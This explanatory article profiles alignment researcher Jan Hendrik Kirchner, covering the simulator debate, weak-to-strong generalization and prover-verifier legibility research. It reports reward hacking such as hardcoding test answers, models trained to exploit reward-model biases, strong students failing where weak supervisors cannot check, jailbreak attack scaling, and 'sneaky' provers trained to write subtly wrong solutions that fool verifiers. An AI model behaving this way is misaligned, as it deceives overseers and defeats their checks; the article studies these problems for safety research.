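# Jan Hendrik Kirchner's path from OpenAI Superalignment to Anthropic

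## Kirchner's career, blog and central research problem

Jan Hendrik Kirchner is a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Kirchner works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when those people cannot check what the systems do. Kirchner trained in computational neuroscience and worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before joining Anthropic. At OpenAI they took part in Superalignment, a 2023–2024 team and programme for aligning AI systems much more capable than people.

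Much of Kirchner's work on alignment, written with many co-authors, concerns the practical problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. The problem comes from the way developers turn a language model into an assistant. The model first learns to predict text. In post-training, people compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers as those people would. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on the comparisons. The assistant improves when raters can tell good work from bad, but otherwise it gets better at producing whatever impresses them. For example, if raters regularly prefer tidy programs with hidden bugs to clumsy ones that work, training pushes the model towards writing the buggy ones.

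Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, told Filan in a 2023 interview (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*) that he did not expect the method to scale. It assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing, but nobody could read through the output of an AI workforce equivalent to millions of researchers. He preferred scalable oversight, which means methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot evaluate unaided. In debate, one such method, two AI systems defend opposing answers and attack each other's case, and a human judge picks the winner. A judge who would never find a bug in a long program may still be able to confirm it once a debater points to the line. Debate helps only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones, which researchers have to test by experiment.

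Kirchner's papers take other approaches to the problem. A 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalization tested what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, a 2024 paper trained models to write solutions that readers can check, and a 2026 study assigned alignment experiments to AI agents.

### From the visual cortex to Anthropic

Kirchner's profile on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, describes them as a doctoral student in computational neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt. The description is long out of date, since the same profile lists posts from 2026. They studied synaptic organization and activity patterns in the developing visual cortex, according to the biography in Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner*.

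One puzzle in neuroscience is how far different brains arrive at the same solutions. In a LessWrong comment, Kirchner noted that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons tuned to particular orientations. The clustering of synapses by preferred orientation, which Kirchner has studied, occurs in only some animals. Kirchner concluded that broad principles recur across species while the details depend on anatomy, ancestry and environment. The same puzzle arises between people and machines. If an AI system forms roughly the concepts people have, they can hope to direct it toward what they value. Otherwise, somebody has to translate between its concepts and theirs. Kirchner and Samuel Nellessen took up that translation problem in a November 2022 blog post that drew on the neuroscience of learning.

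Kirchner's work at OpenAI is known mainly through papers. Foresight Institute credits him with contributions to the GPT-4 technical report and to weak-to-strong generalization, and with work on watermarking language model output and identifying AI-written text. It doesn't give his job title or any dates.

Part of this work took place on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which began in mid-2023 under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. Leike told Filan that the goal was to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people, within four years, by mid-2027. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured as of mid-2023. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, establish that it could be trusted, and use it to help align its more capable successors.

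Filan objected to this plan that a system that is creative, plans well and understands how AI goes wrong already sounded dangerous, and he asked what would be left for it to solve if its builders knew how to align it. Leike answered that the system could do useful work on small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting a follow-up experiment to a paper, without pursuing goals of its own over years. Superintelligence would raise further problems, because it would act in far more settings and people would need much stronger assurance about it, but each generation of automated researchers could help align the next.

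The reply is reasonable, but it depends on people being able to grade the small tasks. Leike suggested that a person could ask whether a proposed research direction looked better than any they would have thought of themselves. That is hard to judge, and it gets harder as the proposals get better. So the plan ran into the supervision problem at its first step, which helps explain why Superalignment invested in supervision research.

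Leike resigned in May 2024, citing safety concerns, and joined Anthropic within the month. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reports that he announced he would work there on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. He has since co-led Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to his MATS profile, *Jan Leike*. Superalignment ended in 2024, three years before its deadline.

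Kirchner also moved to Anthropic, but neither the Foresight biography nor the LessWrong profile gives a date or a reason. Leike's departure doesn't establish when Kirchner moved, and there is no good reason to assume they had the same motives.

### A blog with a gap in it

Kirchner's Substack is titled *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*. An early post, *Applied Mathematical Logic For The Practicing Researcher* (2022), used model theory, a branch of logic, to build a definition of "computational model". It is fairly typical of the blog in applying a formal tool from another field to a question a working scientist might have. The archive shows no posts between January 2023 and June 2025, a period that includes Superalignment's entire existence. Two posts followed in the summer of 2025, one about a homemade AI assistant, and then a series of essays from April 2026 about pricing, statistics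 and fiction, among other things. LessWrong also carries "On Slop", about AI-written work.

Two of Kirchner's early projects bear on his later research. In March 2022 he belonged to a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together for research projects, which wanted to build software for alignment researchers. The team first surveyed those researchers about how they worked, in *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (2022). Respondents spent most of their time reading, talking with colleagues, writing and brainstorming. In *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, which appeared that December, the team explained that it wanted to start building without waiting for better models, so that it would learn what was useful before much more powerful ones arrived. The tools it had in mind kept a person in the loop. The team aimed to speed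 up alignment research with language models more than a year before OpenAI announced Superalignment.

For the other project, described in *This week in fashion* (2023), Kirchner trained a reward model for taste on people's ratings of images. The post starts from the question of why people want luxury clothing. A reader asked what happens when someone's preferences are circular. Kirchner replied under the post that the model averages out accidental slips and, if the preferences really are circular, gives all the items in the circle the same score.

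It is easy to see why. In the usual kind of reward model each item *x* gets a single number *r(x)*, and the predicted chance that a person picks A over B rises with *r(A)* − *r(B)*. Take a rater who always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, equally often. The three differences

*r(A)* − *r(B)*, *r(B)* − *r(C)*, *r(C)* − *r(A)*

add up to zero whatever the scores are, so they cannot all be positive. The best compromise sets each of them to zero. Three firm preferences come out as indifference.

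This is harmless, even sensible, for pictures of clothes, but it also shows the limits of averaging human feedback in general. Random errors cancel out as ratings accumulate, while a reward model learns an error that most raters share as faithfully as it learns anything else. Once a model's work exceeds its raters' ability to judge it, the errors to worry about are mostly shared ones, because the raters miss the same things for the same reasons.

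### Language models as simulators

Around the turn of 2023 Kirchner was also writing about what kind of thing a language model is, starting from an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus that proposed thinking of language models as simulators. A base model, which has had no post-training, has learned only to continue text. To do that well it has to pick up on whatever produced the text, such as a physicist's knowledge, a teenager's slang, or the grudges of a character in a novel. On the simulator view, the model runs the simulation, and the speakers in its output are characters inside it. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Janus' Simulators* illustrates this with Darth Vader. A model playing a friendly assistant will tell a user that it likes them, and a model playing Vader will threaten to destroy them. In both cases the model is producing what the character would say, not reporting its own feelings.

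Kirchner helped to run a seminar series on the idea and tried to formalize it mathematically under the name "semiotic physics". The proposal treated text generation as a dynamical system, which has a state and a rule for moving from one state to the next. Kirchner took the state to be the current token, the word or word fragment the model has just produced. Other participants disagreed, since the next token also depends on the earlier text. Kirchner replied that in higher-order physical systems, too, the next step depends on both the present state and the direction from which the system entered it, and that this doesn't require redefining the state. The framework let them use existing results about how the probability of unusual trajectories shrinks as trajectories get longer. When a reader found that one proposition was wrong as first stated, Kirchner agreed, apologized for wasting people's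 time and rewrote it.

When Kirchner returned to blogging in June 2025, he criticized the simulator view, which he had worked on himself. *the void*, a 17,000-word essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025), prompted the post.

Nostalgebraist argues that a base model can imitate a physicist because its training data includes physicists' writing, but when a company has it play a helpful AI assistant, it must imitate a character that did not exist when people wrote that data. A short system message and some training to be helpful, harmless and honest define the character only loosely. The model fills in the rest from what people have written about AI, including decades of stories about machines that turn on their makers and, more recently, a great deal of research on how AI might deceive and kill people. As assistants become famous, text about them enters the next generation's training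 data and defines the character a little more. People who write about their fears of misaligned AI may therefore be helping to shape the character.

In comments under *the void*, nostalgebraist proposes that alignment researchers keep discussing the risks, and has rejected the reading that they should stop talking. Nostalgebraist also wants to add what is missing, a picture of good AI as detailed and gripping as the stories of bad AI, and thinks developers should accept that they are creating a character whether they mean to or not, write it with care, and be honest with it about its origins. The essay itself aimed only to identify the problem.

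### What post-training adds

Kirchner's reply, *Thoughts on AI Ontology* (2025), calls nostalgebraist's essay a great read but makes two objections. The first is that the essay underestimates post-training. A simulator theorist would like post-training to just turn some of the base model's circuits up and others down, because the theory would then need only small adjustments. Kirchner considers two reasons why nostalgebraist might think post-training works this way, and accepts neither.

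Kirchner thought the claim that post-training is short compared with pretraining might have been true a year or two earlier but was becoming less true all the time. With enough reinforcement learning, they argued, training has a different kind of effect and builds new circuitry.

The other is that users can easily jailbreak an assistant, that is, talk it out of character, which suggests that the character is a thin coat of paint. Kirchner's answer turns on an asymmetry. The defender has to prepare for every attack, while the attacker needs only one that works. As evidence Kirchner cited a result from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization: cutting the chance that a random attempt succeeds by a factor of ten adds only a constant amount to the time a hired attacker needs. Written out, if *p* is that chance and *T* the time to a successful attack, then

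*T* ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀(1/*p*).

Cutting the success rate from one in a thousand to one in a million adds only 3*b* to the attacker's time. A character could be very robust by the first measure and still be jailbroken by a patient human. This is a good argument that weakens jailbreaks as evidence for the thin-coat theory, though it does not show that the theory is false.

For that, Kirchner turned to interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. They wrote that when a model is asked for the best restaurant in San Francisco's Mission district, the circuitry one finds is about restaurants and the Mission, with no sign of the network working out what a helpful AI would answer.

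This was the weakest part of the reply, and the responses focused on it. Garrett Baker, a LessWrong commenter, doubted that interpretability methods were precise enough to separate the two hypotheses. Nostalgebraist asked which results Kirchner meant and listed public evidence that pointed the other way. Some of it came from a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Foresight Institute lists among Kirchner's own research. Such an audit checks whether a model has an objective its developers did not intend. As a test case, the researchers trained a model to exploit known biases of reward models. They found features (patterns of activity that represent a concept) in the model that responded to abstract descriptions of those biases. The same features activated at the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's and helped to cause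 the biased behaviour, which suggests that the model had learned the biases as facts about the assistant.

Nostalgebraist conceded that there is no comparable evidence that models represent the simulator itself, as opposed to the character. But such a representation would be of little use in a model, because the fact that a language model is predicting the assistant hardly narrows down what the assistant will do. If that is right, both sides should expect to find only representations of restaurants and the Mission in the circuitry.

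Researchers at Kirchner's company have since taken a view closer to nostalgebraist's, at least for present models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them. As evidence, they note that features found in a base model usually keep their meaning after post-training, and that the internal direction separating assistant-like characters from others exists before post-training starts. They caution that reused features may simply be easier for current tools to read than new ones, which would make the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is. They also note that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to gain abilities from scratch. They expect post-training on a much larger scale to leave more room for goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no character,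 but they did not find that their theory predicted less well through 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

Kirchner's claim was about the limit of "a lot of RL", so none of this refutes it, but it looks overstated as a description of the assistants of 2025.

### Whether silence would help

Kirchner's second objection was that nostalgebraist had caricatured the people who worry about AI risk. He said LessWrong users had argued for years over whether describing a danger can bring it about, and had kept writing because silence seemed worse and would not guarantee safety. Their posts, he said, are also a tiny share of what is online about AI. He added that the essay offered no alternative and might make matters worse by spelling out for future models why they should turn evil. Part of this objection does not apply, because nostalgebraist was not asking for silence. Nostalgebraist responded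 to the point that the community had already thought about the problem by saying that foreseeing a missile does not stop it from landing.

Kirchner was more receptive to another complaint, that alignment researchers spend too little time talking to the models. Kirchner granted that it was strange that people inside the labs were unfamiliar with the long, odd conversations enthusiasts had recorded. But those enthusiasts were notorious for setups nobody else could reproduce, and Kirchner wanted more experiments with measurable outputs.

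Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) have now run such an experiment on the effect of AI discourse in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant, gave it thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option, and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. The base model, trained on ordinary web text, did so 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, which made up only about 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AI still lowered the rate, from 40% to 6%, but those about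 misbehaving AI made no difference.

Nostalgebraist's mechanism is therefore real, at least in small models and on multiple-choice questions. Kirchner's argument depends on how much of the effect survives post-training. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, commenting on nostalgebraist's essay, had predicted that post-training would overwhelm it, because he thought talk of misalignment might shift the odds between a good and a bad character by a couple of bits, while post-training would shift them much further. Tice and colleagues put all their models through identical post-training, and the gap persisted. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

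That counts against swamping, with two reservations. The post-training consisted of imitating example conversations and learning from pairs of better and worse answers, not the heavy reinforcement learning Kirchner had in mind. Its safety examples also dealt mostly with misuse by users, so it included little direct training against the deception and power-seeking that the scenarios tested.

The results favour Kirchner's conclusion about silence, though partly for nostalgebraist's reasons. Deleting discussion of AI from the training data helped much less than adding good examples. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

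Sam Marks, the first author of the persona paper, had raised a different difficulty in the discussion under *the void*. Even if people filled the training data with portrayals of admirable machines, developers would still accidentally reward a model for bad behaviour that their checks missed, such as passing a programming test by writing the expected answers into the code. A model rewarded for cheating learns something about its character that even a lot of uplifting fiction is unlikely to undo. Marks suggested either telling the model during training that such shortcuts are allowed, so that taking them would not count as evidence of bad character, or improving oversight until developers stopped rewarding the cheating at all. He thought the second remedy would probably be enough whatever the training data contained.

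## Weak-to-strong generalization: learning from a weaker supervisor

Better oversight would remove mistakes from the training signal. It would also help if a capable model could learn what its supervisors meant despite the mistakes in their labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested whether this happens. Its authors were Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov, Kirchner, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Manas Joglekar, Leike, Sutskever and Jeff Wu, all then at OpenAI.

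In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on, so the team used a small language model supervising a large one as an analogy for a person supervising a more capable AI. They hoped the supervisor could draw out abilities the large model already had. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some ability to judge whether code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to get it to use that ability. The danger is that a large model trained to match a small model's labels will match the mistakes in them too.

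### The procedure and its score

The experiment needs a task with known answers, and the researchers split its examples in half. They fine-tune (further train) the small model on the true labels of one half to make the weak supervisor. The supervisor then labels the other half, with some errors. The researchers fine-tune the large model on those flawed labels to make the strong student. Finally, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model, called the ceiling, on true labels to see how well it can do with perfect supervision.

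The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In a made-up example, the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%. PGR is then (80 − 60) / (90 − 60), or two thirds. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 60% and have a PGR of zero.

The measure has two weaknesses. It is relative, so a student that scores 62%, with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 63%, also has a PGR of two thirds, even though it gained only two points. It also requires true labels, so nobody can calculate it on the tasks that motivate the research, where people don't know the right answers.

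### Language, chess and human preferences

The team used base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The student outperformed its supervisor in almost every pairing, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

The best results came from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the team had turned into yes-or-no questions. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest supervisors. Larger students recovered a larger share, and the largest often recovered more than half.

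In chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best move, the trend was the opposite. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it fell as the student grew and was near zero for the smallest supervisors. A large student could beat its supervisor and still do worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a human rater had preferred, which is what a reward model does. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%, even with a supervisor not much smaller than themselves. This task is the closest of the three to how developers align models, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

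They found partial remedies that worked on different tasks. Bootstrapping helped in chess, where the supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which then labelled puzzles for an even larger one. The same method did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modelling. For reward modelling, the team first trained the large model to predict the text of the conversations, including both good and bad answers, without labels showing which answers the raters preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, presumably because it made the relevant concepts more prominent in the model.

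### The confidence loss

The most successful remedy, for the language tasks, changed what the student trains on. Let *f(x)* be the probability the student gives to "yes" on example *x*, and *f*ₓ the weak supervisor's probability for the same example. Cross-entropy, written CE, is a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The student minimizes

*L* = (1 − α) · CE(*f(x)*, *f*ₓ) + α · CE(*f(x)*, *f̂(x)*).

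The first term is ordinary training on the supervisor's labels. In the second, *f̂(x)* is the student's current answer, rounded to 1 if *f(x)* is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. This term rewards the student for confidence in its current answers. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. It starts at zero, so the student at first learns only from the supervisor's labels, and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. The threshold is adjusted so that exactly half of each batch rounds to "yes", matching the equal split of answers in the datasets. This keeps the student from becoming confident that every answer is "yes".

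The two terms together amount to training on a blended label, (1 − α)*f*ₓ + α*f̂(x)*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary training moves the student towards 0.4, which would change its answer to "no". In the blended label, the student's 0.8 counts as 1 because it is above the threshold. With α at 0.75, the label is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student's answer stays "yes" and its probability rises slightly.

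That is an improvement only if the student was right. The formula contains no information about the truth, so it reinforces a student's confident errors just as readily. It assumes that when the two models disagree and the student is confident, the student is usually correct. This assumption becomes more reliable as the gap between the models widens, and the results fit that pattern. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. Where it worked, students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a handful of cases their answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels used in training.

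The method also needs a task with few possible answers and a rough estimate of how common each answer is, so it doesn't work for most of what people ask an assistant to do.

EleutherAI, a group that works on open models, repeated the language experiments with a student of 8 billion parameters and a supervisor of half a billion. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets where there was any gap to close. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, which is weak evidence of a benefit (*p* = 0.135 on a paired *t*-test). The confidence loss had also shown little effect at that scale in the 2023 results, so the replication supports the basic phenomenon but did not test the jump to 80%.

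### Would a superhuman model copy human mistakes?

Burns and colleagues named two main ways their analogy might fail, both of which would make the results look too good. One is that a future model may be very good at copying its supervisor, errors included. Their students were bad at this, and larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often. But a future model will have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it will be able to predict what a person would say about an answer, including any mistakes, and training on human labels rewards exactly that.

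The team tried an extreme version of this by adding the supervisor's label to every prompt and asking the student what it thought, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell almost to zero, from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

Another experiment kept the number of wrong labels fixed but changed which labels were wrong. When the errors were random, the student did far better than its labels, because the errors had no pattern to learn. When the errors came from a supervisor that the student could imitate exactly, the student barely improved on it. Human errors on hard questions lie somewhere between these extremes, and their position strongly affects how well the method would work with human supervisors. The same distinction between random and shared errors matters for reward models.

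Later theory gives a reason for this. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an early framework in which the student does better than its supervisor when it is unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a related inequality from work by Charikar and colleagues:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε).

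Misfit is how far the student's predictions end up from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that is small under favourable conditions. For squared error, each possible set of predictions can be pictured as a point in space. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. If the truth is also reachable and the reachable region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), the student's squared distance from the truth is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the squared distance between the student and the supervisor. A student that can reproduce its supervisor exactly has a misfit of zero and no guaranteed gain.

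This analysis is elegant but hard to reconcile with the experiments. A larger model can reach more points, including the supervisor's mistakes, so capacity alone should make large students worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* similarly argues that such analyses don't explain why the effect usually requires a larger student.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied simplified networks in which the stronger model is the wider one. They found that the student's error can scale as the square of its teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error by a factor of ten cuts the student's by a factor of a hundred. With other stopping times and targets, the student's gain over its teacher can scale differently or vanish.

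*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) presents a more pessimistic framework, in which training on weak labels does not converge on the right answer however many labels there are. The 2023 experiments showed something similar. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell before it had seen the whole dataset once, because it learned the task first and then the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to PGR on the language tasks, but the team could find that moment only by using the true labels.

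### Answers the model has already seen

The other weakness of the analogy is that the strong models were pretrained on internet text, which almost certainly included simple science questions much like the test questions, with answers written by people. If a model learns a superhuman ability in some other way, such as by trial and error, its pretraining data won't contain such examples, and the ability may be harder to draw out.

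To check whether the effect depended on this, the team tested image models. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were built on DINO models, which were pretrained on images without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The stronger student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones, which gives a PGR of about 42%. So a model can generalize beyond its supervisor even when its pretraining included no labels, at least when the task is recognizing everyday objects.

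Leakage is probably a bigger problem now than it was in 2023. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that recent base models can reproduce complete benchmark questions, together with reference answers that were not in their input. Rerunning the language experiments on such models with public datasets would measure memorization as well as generalization.

Even without leakage, the method needs the right concept to be prominent in the student. Evidence for this comes from related research that tries to draw out a model's knowledge without labels. In one test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The unsupervised method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with a poem's quality.

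More worryingly, another concept may be more prominent than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test this. Most methods sorted one dataset of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked which were true. The researchers also tested methods that train on easy examples with reliable labels, and found none that worked reliably. Weak labels on the task itself might steer a model better than reliable labels on easy examples, but if the supervisors share the political bias, their labels will also follow political leaning.

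### Mistakes where the supervisor cannot see them

PGR is an average, so a high score doesn't show which questions the student still gets wrong. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) worried that a strong model might behave well where its supervisor could check and badly elsewhere.

They had weak models teach stronger ones to prefer harmless answers, using models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Then they added a second goal that conflicted with the first. In one version, whenever the student favoured the harmful answer, training strengthened that preference. In another, the student also trained on examples that rewarded helpfulness. Either conflict made the student fail on some cases it would otherwise have got right. The researchers' "deception score" is the share of these new failures that fell on cases the strong model knew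 and the supervisor didn't. A model counted as knowing a case if it was at least 75% confident in the right answer after training on true labels.

In the reward-modelling experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. The scores rose with the gap between the models, partly because a stronger student has more knowledge that its supervisor lacks. But they grew faster than the number of cases where the student had such knowledge, and Yang and colleagues concluded that stronger models are also more prone to deceive.

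"Deceive" seems too strong. Where a supervisor is unsure, its labels push the student only weakly, or in the wrong direction, so the student will follow a competing goal in those cases first. That would happen even if the student had no information about what its supervisor knew. It would also explain why the researchers saw no improvement when they trained only on labels that were both confident and correct, since this gives the student no signal on the uncertain cases. They acknowledged a similar ambiguity in a version without a competing goal, where the failures might reflect a higher rate of wrong labels.

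But the innocent explanation is hardly more comforting for a developer, because either way the failures are concentrated where nobody would catch them. Passing the supervision through an intermediate model reduced the scores but did not solve the problem.

The 2023 paper assumed that base models would be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so would have no reason to deceive anyone. That assumption doesn't answer Yang and colleagues, because the failures they describe require only two conflicting training goals, which every commercial assistant has.

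Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for the same pattern in Llama models, using four combinations of training methods on two datasets. They measured what share of the student's errors were confident errors on questions where the supervisor was close to undecided. The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%. When the dataset and the supervisor's training were the same, the share was always higher for students trained by reinforcement learning than for students that imitated preferred answers. This matters because Burns and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy but never trained an assistant against it.

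The best warning sign was the spread in the student's confidence, which had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of blind-spot errors. That correlation comes from only eight data points, so it needs further testing.

### The method since 2023

Much of the recent work tries to make the student more selective about which of the supervisor's labels it learns from. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model first judges whether it needs the supervisor's label for a question. The paper acknowledges that this judgement might not hold up if strong models deceive weak ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports nearly lossless results from learning when to trust the supervisor. It also describes how confidently wrong labels can derail the student's learning altogether when the questions differ from those the supervisor trained on. Protecting the student from the supervisor's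 errors in these ways also reduces the supervisor's influence over what the student learns.

Kirchner returned to the problem at Anthropic. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Kirchner, Joe Benton and Leike, reported a new human baseline in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, using a student with 4 billion parameters and a supervisor with half a billion, and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The models and data differ from those of 2023, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but preferences were evidently still hard. AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97, though one of their best methods brought no measurable gain when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

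Because its results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI concluded that developers need to check whether a student has generalized as they hoped. To do so, they need some answers they can trust more than the unaided judgement of the people supervising it.

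## Legibility: training models to write solutions people can check

One way to get more trustworthy judgements is to make the work easier to judge. Readers who are less capable than a model can still check its solutions if they can follow each step and spot any mistake. But Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that training a model only to get right answers can make its solutions harder to check. Kirchner and Yining Chen contributed equally and tossed a coin for the order of their names. Their co-authors were Harri Edwards, Leike, Nat McAleese and Yuri Burda. The project was part of Superalignment.

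The team started with a model from the GPT-4 family that already wrote tidy solutions to school mathematics problems, and trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The model got more answers right, but it began solving each question in several ways, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. People given only 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Legibility declined most on questions the model could not reliably solve, where people most need to check its work.

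### Correct, persuasive and legible

OpenAI's summary includes a problem about three people's ages. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? A sound solution is that Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45.

The researchers also trained the model to write wrong solutions on purpose. An early one gives Shawna's age as 9 and then miscalculates 5 × 9 as 36. A later one gives her age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The later error is harder to catch because both multiplications are right, but the solution wrongly uses the father's multiple to work out Shawna's age.

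A solution is correct if it reaches the right answer, and persuasive if the reader accepts it. If the right answer is 45, a solution that reaches 75 is wrong but may still be persuasive, while a page of gibberish that ends in 45 is correct but persuades nobody. A solution is legible if the reader can tell that it is right and would have rejected a similar-looking wrong one. Legibility therefore depends on the reader and on which wrong solutions in the same style that reader could accept.

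Kirchner and colleagues turned this into two conditions on a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which judges them. Completeness means the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one written to fool it by a prover of the same kind. Real models can meet these conditions only approximately.

### The original game

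*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of training a prover and a verifier against each other. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question, and a more powerful prover always argues for "yes", even when the correct answer is "no". In one toy task, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates and the verifier looks there, which saves it a search if there is a plus sign. If there isn't, the verifier won't find one at any coordinates the prover sends. Verifiers trained this way learned to use the prover's messages without being deceived, while those trained alongside provers that always cooperated were easy to deceive.

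Anil and colleagues proved that a prover that has to commit to its strategy first does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier instead commits to a way of checking before it sees the question, and the prover then responds, the game works as intended, and its stable outcomes are exactly those in which the checking is complete and sound.

The 2024 paper applied the game to language models and to problems with many possible answers, so the prover has to find the answer as well as argue for it. In the yes-or-no game, the prover becomes an adversary whenever the truth is "no", but a word problem always has a right answer to argue for. The researchers therefore made the adversary a separate role. They proved a similar result about stable outcomes for their version, but it assumes a prover that can produce any solution to any problem. The theorem supports the design but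 does not guarantee that training will succeed.

### The training loop

The team took problems from GSM, a set of grade-school word problems with known answers, and added 100,000 more generated with ChatGPT. They split the problems in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones. Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had some extra training on mathematical text, including human-written derivations. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

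Each round has two phases. In the first, the verifier learns to score right solutions higher than wrong ones to the same problem. This is much like training a reward model, except that the labels come from known answers instead of people's preferences. In round zero, all the solutions come from the starting prover, so the wrong ones contain only its natural mistakes.

In the second phase, the prover trains against that verifier. The prover is a single model that randomly gets either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" prompt for each problem. The sneaky prompt asks for a coherent explanation with a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid. Training rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. The researchers then add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start another round with fresh copies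 of both models.

To write the reward in symbols, let *V(x, z)* be the verifier's score for solution *z* to problem *x*. Let *V′(x, z)* be that score minus the average for the solutions the prover wrote to the same problem in the same role. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and let *h* be 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky one. Then

*R* = *c* · *h* · *V′(x, z)* if *V′(x, z)* > 0, and *R* = −1 otherwise.

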